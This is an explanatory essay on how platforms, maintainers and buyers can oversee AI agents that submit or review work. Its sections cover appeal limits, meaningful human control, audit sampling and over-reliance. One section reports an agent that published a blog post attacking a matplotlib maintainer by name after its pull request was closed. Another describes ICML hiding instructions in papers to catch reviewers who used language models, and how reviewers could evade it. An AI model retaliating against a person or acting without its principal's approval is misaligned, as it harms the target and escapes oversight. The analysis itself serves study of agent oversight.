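According to the agent instructions used in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Moltbook may require an agent to solve an arithmetic problem hidden in distorted text before its post appears, and ten failures lead to suspension. This check doesn't test whether the post is harmful.

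### Limiting submissions without shutting people out

A platform that expects a flood of agent-written reports or appeals could restrict who may submit them, or have people rate the cases.

| Measure | What it can stop | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | A few people sending very many submissions | People who often suffer wrongful removals or see many harmful posts |
| Deposit or fee | Submissions with little chance of success | People who can't afford it or have no means of online payment |
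| Proof of a human appellant | Networks of fake accounts | People without accepted documents, or who can't safely identify themselves |
| Human ratings | Weak submissions that an agent might accept | People whose cases attract too few raters or only hostile ones |

A limit per person wouldn't prevent the surge in the example if 60,000 different authors each appealed once. It could also harm a journalist who posts war footage every day if the platform keeps removing it by mistake. A limit that depends on past results is fairer. X requires an AI note writer to pass quality checks on 50 notes before people rate its work, and then sets a daily quota. The quota depends on the writer's score, which is the share of its recent notes that were helpful minus the share that were unhelpful. A writer that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500.

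The quality checks kept few writers out. Miller and colleagues report that, of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes and only 5 failed the checks. Most of the others either never submitted enough test notes or passed but didn't publish.

In the EU, a fixed cap on appeals could conflict with the right to complain about each decision. But the Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports or complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. Platforms must consider both the number of unfounded submissions and their share of the total, which protects someone who submits many good reports and a few bad ones.

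A refundable deposit would discourage weak appeals more than strong ones. Suppose the platform keeps a $1 deposit if the appeal fails. Someone with a 5% chance of success would appeal only if restoring the post were worth more than $19 to them, while someone with a 90% chance would appeal if it were worth more than 11 cents. But a scammer who expects to earn $50 from a restored advertisement would still pay, and an author with a strong case but no bank card couldn't appeal. The DSA requires internal complaints to be free of charge, which rules out a fee and probably a deposit. It does allow independent dispute bodies to charge users a nominal fee.

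Proof that an appellant is human shows that a person is behind the account, but not that they wrote or even read the appeal. A distorted-text puzzle wouldn't prove even that much, since Moltbook expects agents to solve one. A platform that also bans help from agents will shut out some disabled people and people who can't write well in its language. Agarwal and colleagues note that groups who appeal less get less protection from checks based on appeals, and an agent could help them appeal more.

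A difficult identity check also carries legal risk in the EU, where complaint systems must be easy to access. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions break the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

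Human ratings don't require the contributor to pay or prove anything, but they depend on volunteers. A Community Note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status, and 54% of the notes still without a verdict had fewer than that. An appeal in a language with few raters could remain undecided indefinitely. Raters would also have to see the removed post, which could spread the harm or expose private information. Ratings are therefore better suited to public notes than to appeals, where they could at most inform the staff who supervise the decision.

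A platform could let every author appeal each removal once, with or without an agent, and restrict only people who repeatedly submit unfounded complaints. In the example, it would still have to handle 60,000 appeals a day, so it would need a more accurate reviewing agent.

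## What people on both sides must keep in their own hands

Even a more accurate reviewing agent would make some wrong decisions, and somebody would still have to answer for them. No platform can have a person read 60,000 appeals a day, and a busy maintainer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Both need to know how much they can hand over to agents and still control the outcome.

### Two conditions for control

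*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The paper is mainly about weapons, but researchers have since applied its account to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars (Kozlovski, 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*).

- *Tracking:* the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.
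- *Tracing:* at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

A system can give right answers and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A reviewing agent that accepts code because it resembles earlier accepted code could likewise be right for months, then wrongly accept a change that looks familiar but does something new.

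| Principal | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | The agent's changes serve the contributor's purpose, even when it answers objections | The contributor can explain the change and knows that they answer for it |
| Maintainer | Verdicts follow the project's requirements, and change when those change | A maintainer knows what the agent tends to miss and accepts responsibility for merging |

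In the date example, suppose the maintainer's agent objects that exported files use a different date format, and the contributor's agent changes the exports to match. If the contributor's own spreadsheets depend on the old format, their agent has satisfied the other side with a change that hurts the contributor. A contributor who doesn't read the second version won't find out until the spreadsheets break.

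A maintainer who signs the reviewing agent's report without reading it would have signed even if the report had approved a security hole, so the signature doesn't depend on any reason for or against the change. It also doesn't show that the maintainer understands the change or the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on, and so is "in the loop" but has no meaningful control.

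People can still be in control without reading every case, because responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. Similarly, a maintainer who has tested the agent, knows its error rates and limits it to documentation may meet both conditions for a spelling correction that nobody read. The testing and the limit put the maintainer in control, so signing each correction would add nothing.

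A system can fail the tracing condition if some people understand it and others are responsible for it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same can happen with a vendor and a maintainer if the vendor knows what its reviewing agent misses and the terms of service make the maintainer responsible.

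A person named as responsible also needs to be equipped to intervene. Kozlovski argues that it isn't enough for the maker of a self-driving car to designate the safety driver as responsible. The driver would also need suitable training and a practical way to intervene. Similarly, a maintainer needs the agent's error rates, enough time to look at a case, and the power to stop a merge.

Sometimes the principal's reasons don't settle which option to choose. One bid may be cheaper and another quicker, and the buyer's criteria may not specify how much a week saved is worth. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. An agent will pick a bid anyway, but the buyer's reasons won't explain the choice. A person should make that trade-off and record it, preferably by correcting the criteria before the next tender.

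Control doesn't guarantee a good decision either. A buyer who tells an agent to favour a friend's company has full control of it.

### Which decisions agents may settle

How much a person should decide depends on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Agents may settle it, such as a spelling correction | One person approves, such as a small order with no refund |
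| High stakes | One person approves, such as a new login page that the project can switch off | A person for each principal approves, such as a year's supply contract |

Both people need to approve a decision only when it commits both of them. Merging code commits the project, so the maintainer can decide alone. But only the contributor can promise to help maintain the code or confirm that they have the right to share it, and their agent shouldn't do either on its own. The stakes also include harm to people outside the exchange, such as the author of a reported post.

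A decision is easy to reverse only if somebody would notice the mistake in time. Maintainers can undo a merge in a minute, but they can't take back passwords that the merged code leaked over the previous month.

A person should also confirm a refusal when the submitter could lose a lot from a mistake. A supplier whose bid is wrongly rejected on the day of the deadline may lose the contract, while a contributor who can resubmit tomorrow loses little.

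An agent's approvals need a limit on the total as well as on each decision. If a buyer's agent may approve invoices of up to £500, a supplier's agent could split a £5,000 bill into ten invoices. The buyer can also cap the weekly amount for each supplier. Either agent may escalate a case, but neither should be able to raise a limit or reclassify a decision as low-stakes.

Reviewers already seem to think this way. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries and asked how likely each was to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

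| Change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Restructuring said to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

For cleanup and security code, the kind of change mattered far more than who wrote it. Authorship mattered most for restructuring, where the reviewer has to trust a claim that the tests may not cover. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so the effect of authorship may be smaller than measured.

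### Sharing out 40 hours

Suppose a project has 40 hours of human reviewing time a week and each case takes ten minutes, so people can review 240 cases. The project receives 2,000 submissions a week, and two reviewing agents judge each one. People read all 60 high-stakes cases, all 100 on which the agents disagree, and 80 chosen at random from those that both agents accepted. The results in the last column are invented.

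| Submissions | Number | Human reviews | Hours | Bad submissions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 60 | 60 | 10.0 | 9 |
| Agents disagree | 100 | 100 | 16.7 | 40 |
| Both agents accept | 1,500 | 80 | 13.3 | 4 |
| Both agents reject | 340 | 0 | 0 | – |

The random reviews find about one bad submission every three hours, while reviews of disagreements find more than two an hour. The random reviews therefore look like a poor use of time, and a manager under pressure would be tempted to cut them first.

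Finding 4 bad submissions in a sample of 80 suggests there are about 75 in the whole group of 1,500, more than in the high-stakes and disputed cases combined. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 185. Reading more disputed cases won't reveal these submissions, because they all pass without an objection. If both reviewing agents share the contributor's blind spot, they will both accept the faulty work.

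Cutting the random reviews from 80 to 20 would leave a 36% chance of finding no bad submissions, compared with under 2% now. The project might then conclude that its agents had improved. It would also lose its check on the other categories, because a security change wrongly labelled as low-stakes would probably end up among the undisputed acceptances.

Software that the agents can't influence should draw the sample of submissions for people to check, after the reviewing agents have given their verdicts. Contributors' agents then can't learn in advance which submissions no person will check.

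When reviewers run short of time, they can postpone disputed cases. If each high-stakes case takes 30 minutes instead of ten, the 60 cases fill 30 hours and leave time for only 60 other reviews. Disputed submissions are the ones to postpone because the project can hold them until next week without letting anything bad in, while undisputed ones go in whether or not anyone samples them. If the backlog keeps growing, the project should accept fewer submissions for review.

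With this split, the project learns nothing about the 340 submissions that both agents rejected. Some contributors will ask a person to look again, but others will give up. Occasionally, the project could postpone 20 disputed cases and read 20 randomly chosen rejections instead.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes how to review a small code change in ten minutes. The reviewer first judges the size and risk of the change, then checks whether it weakens any automated tests. The reviewer spends the next two minutes looking for new functions that duplicate existing ones, then three minutes, the longest step, following the most important piece of logic from input to output. Finally, the reviewer checks security and asks for evidence, such as a test that fails on the old code.

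GitHub argues that this is worth a person's time because the person knows about past incidents and operating limits that nobody has written down. The guide also recommends first running Copilot, GitHub's own product. That can save time on disputed cases, but a person auditing a random case should still start from the submission.

Many projects have only one person to do all this. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study of 25,264 agent-written pull requests from mid-2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer did all the reading, correcting and merging. In small teams, that developer may also have prompted the agent. If so, their approval satisfies a rule that one person must approve, but it doesn't provide an independent review.

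### When a person makes the verdict worse

Adding a person doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. Let *e* be the share of the agent's verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the person corrects, and *h* the share of right verdicts that the person wrongly overturns. The person improves accuracy only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*h*

Suppose the person corrects 40% of the agents' wrong verdicts and overturns 5% of their right ones. If the agents are wrong in 40% of disputed cases, the person fixes 16 verdicts in every 100 and spoils 3. If the agents are wrong in 5% of routine cases, the person fixes 2 and spoils nearly 5. The person fixes more verdicts than they spoil only when the agents' error rate is above about 11%.

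This is a reason for people to focus their decisions on difficult cases. The random audit is still useful, because its main purpose is to measure what gets through review. But the auditor should confirm a fault, for example by reproducing it, before overturning an acceptance.

A principal can estimate *c* and *h* with cases whose answers it knows. It would have people judge some cases alone and others with the agent's report, including some reports that are wrong. If people miss far more faults when a report approves the work, they are relying on the report too much. If their verdicts with the report are no better than the agent's alone, their approval mostly adds delay.

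### AI reviews against expert reviews

King and Worthington provide the strongest published evidence that experts may add little. They used 124 draft papers and 134 reviews by experts whom a Harvard service had chosen and paid well. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review above the human one in 87–100% of pairs, overall and in every area. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors who judged some pairs blind also preferred the AI reviews in most cases.

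Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that models produce similar output, so one model is poorly suited to evaluating another's review. Li also doubts that editors could assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its author or reviewer did. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also calls the method flawed.

King and Worthington anticipated part of this. They used a judge from a different model family, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style as a check, and compared the reviews' claims with the papers. These steps address style and factual errors better than they address which criticisms matter. A long review can also look better than it is. Dudík cites an earlier conference experiment in which people rated reviews more highly after researchers lengthened them without adding anything useful.

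The experiment also tested only one purpose of review. The Harvard service told its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether a paper met a journal's standard. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but would leave publication decisions to an accountable editor with trusted human reviewers. Li adds that no study has tested AI reviews in the ordinary process, where authors must answer every comment. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

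Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts, in which editors who didn't know the source of each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists judge each criticism separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

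Human reviewers also miss obvious flaws. In another experiment that Dudík cites, only 1 of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had inserted. A better reason to keep people in the process is that they notice different things. In the earlier study of *Nature* papers, two human reviewers' criticisms overlapped far less than two AI reviewers' did. Even a person who reviews less well than the agent on average can catch problems that every agent misses.

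### What the ICML experiment can tell us

The randomised experiment at ICML 2026 compared a ban on language models with a looser policy. Papers that the organisers moved to the ban had an acceptance rate of 27.0%, against 26.5% for those that stayed under the looser policy. Because a person submitted the review in both cases, the experiment doesn't settle whether people add anything.

The policy changed how reviewers worked. Among randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser policy. But on 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale of 1 to 6.

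The difference in AI use was only about 13 percentage points, so this result doesn't rule out a larger effect from full automation. The 95% confidence interval for the score difference runs from −0.067 to 0.071. If the policy affected scores only through those 13 points, replacing all human-written reviews could still raise or lower them by about half a point. This estimate is rough because the detector makes mistakes and can't show who made the judgement.

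In the survey afterwards, 76.2% of reviewers who used a model said it improved their reviews, and 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. These answers are self-reported, and at least one reviewer admitted that the model may have changed their final judgement.

### Over-reliance and persuasion

People who oversee automated systems tend to accept the systems' output, according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. They often have little time and see only part of the situation, and these limits are usually the reason for installing the system.

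Labelling work as AI-written may not make people more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers therefore need extra time for a complicated submission, or the contributor should split it into parts that a person can follow.

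An escalated case may also come with an agent's argument for one side. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The effect on reviews may be smaller, because a code reviewer can test claims that a potential donor usually can't. But a principal shouldn't assume that experience makes a reviewer immune to persuasion.

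Like a reviewing agent, the person should record a verdict before reading the argument, and a reason for any later change. If the verdict changes without a new fact to support it, the principal can send the case to a second person. When the argument is necessary, the person should also see the other side's argument, since people in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment didn't improve after hearing only one side.

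### Who bears the cost of review

A contributor can have an agent produce a change in minutes, but the maintainer has to spend their own time checking it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 60.7%, and a major one for 25.9%. One respondent called it unfair when a change saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour.

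Most respondents didn't want to refuse AI-written work outright. Before starting a review, 66.5% required the work to pass automated tests, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague, generic description, which 64.9% selected.

Rahman and colleagues' second paper, which appears to use the same survey, asked what evidence was enough for approval.

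| Answer | For human-written changes | For AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour are enough | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Being able to reason through every critical case is enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

In a questionnaire, reviewers said they were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code than for human-written code, but less willing to approve a change because the tests passed. A generated test can repeat a mistake in the generated code. The answers show what reviewers say they need, not whether meeting those needs prevents faults.

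When deciding whether to trust a newcomer's AI-written change, 82.4% of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to feedback, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that a contributor can hardly respond well without understanding the change, but Lamb's experience suggests this is doubtful when an agent can write the response. A maintainer who needs to know that a person understands a high-stakes change could ask for a short call.

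For ordinary changes, the project can shift some of the work back to the contributor. Respondents suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open, discussing ideas before anyone submits code, and requiring more evidence for riskier changes. A contributor who changes a database, for instance, would supply a trial run and a plan for undoing the change. If the project closes a submission under these rules, it should tell the contributor what is missing and how to reopen it.

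### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had set the task aside for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

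Shambaugh could refuse the code but couldn't stop the agent from publishing, and didn't know who could. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the post attacking him. If that is true, the attack didn't follow from any decision the operator had made about Shambaugh. But the operator had chosen to let the agent publish without approval, so responsibility for the attack can be traced to that choice.

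Publishing an accusation about a named person can do serious harm, and it is hard to reverse because readers may copy the post before the author removes it. An agent's principal should approve any such post. A project can require each agent to have a human contact who answers messages and can switch the agent off. Contributors with good reason to hide their names could give them to the hosting platform, which would pass on urgent complaints. These measures don't prevent an attack, but they give the target someone to contact.

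### Records and signed authority

To trace a decision afterwards, each side needs a record that doesn't depend on its agent's own account. For an important case it should show:

- the principal and a human contact
- the model, instructions and tools that the agent used
- the exact version of the submission under review
- the files the agent opened and the tests it ran
- each objection, and the evidence that resolved it
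- who approved the decision, and what that person examined

The last item shows whether the person who approved the report considered it or signed it without reading it. Rahman and colleagues propose that contributors also state what a person revised by hand, which assumptions remain untested, and who will maintain the result.

The other side also needs to know what an agent may agree to. A principal can issue a mandate that names the agent, the kinds of agreement it may make, a maximum value and an expiry date. A *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, lets the recipient check that the principal issued the mandate and that nobody has altered it.

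A mandate that states a buyer's true maximum would reveal it to the seller's agent. The buyer could instead state a much higher general ceiling in the mandate and have a separate program enforce the real limit, or specify that the agent may negotiate but only a named person may accept an offer.

### Whether an agent's promise binds its principal

In the United States, a principal can't escape a contract just because no person read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts that electronic agents helped form, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

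The state act sometimes lets a person undo a mistake they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. That rule doesn't obviously help a buyer whose own agent agreed to a bad price, though ordinary rules about fraud and mistake may still apply.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may be unable to rely on an action that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

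People should tell the other side about any limits on what their agent can agree to. If a buyer privately tells an agent not to spend more than £1,000 and the agent exceeds that limit, the buyer may not be able to cancel the order if the supplier's agent had no reason to doubt it. A rule that no agreement is final until a named person confirms it is clearer, provided that both sides receive it before negotiations begin.

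### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much. Organisations that use such systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are closer to the tracing condition than to a rule that someone must sign each decision.

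The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Hiring is one of the listed uses, so the duties will cover an agent that screens résumés. The list doesn't mention reviewing code or conference papers, scoring suppliers' bids, or deciding appeals about posts. However, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act separately requires staff to supervise appeals. A buyer or maintainer whose use isn't listed can still follow the duties for listed uses as a checklist.

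### ICML's rejection of 497 papers

A rule that people must judge for themselves has little force if nobody can tell when they haven't. To check whether reviewers followed its ban on language models, ICML hid an instruction in each paper the ban covered, telling any model given the paper to include two phrases in its output. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from about 170,000. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and people checked every match.

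According to Dudík, ICML found that 398 reviewers had broken the ban. All were authors who had to review in return for submitting their own work, and the conference rejected 497 of their papers.

The evidence was unusually strong. The organisers put the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. By comparison, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews could have produced up to 530 false accusations. Detectors also often label a review AI-written when a person wrote it and a model polished it.

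The method still missed most of the rule-breaking. It flagged about 1.5% of reviews written under the ban, while 22.5% of the reviewers who answered the survey admitted using a model. The first figure counts reviews and the second counts people, but that difference can't explain such a wide gap. A reviewer could have avoided detection by copying only part of the paper into a model, or by using a model that didn't follow the hidden instruction.

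Rejecting reviewers' own papers gave them a strong reason to obey the rule, but it also punished co-authors who may not have known about the violation. Banning the reviewer from submitting for a year or more, as some survey respondents suggested, would place more of the penalty on the person who broke the rule. Neither penalty helps the authors whose papers those reviewers reviewed. A matching phrase shows that a model read the paper but doesn't show whether the verdict was wrong, so a person still has to decide whether each of those papers needs another review.
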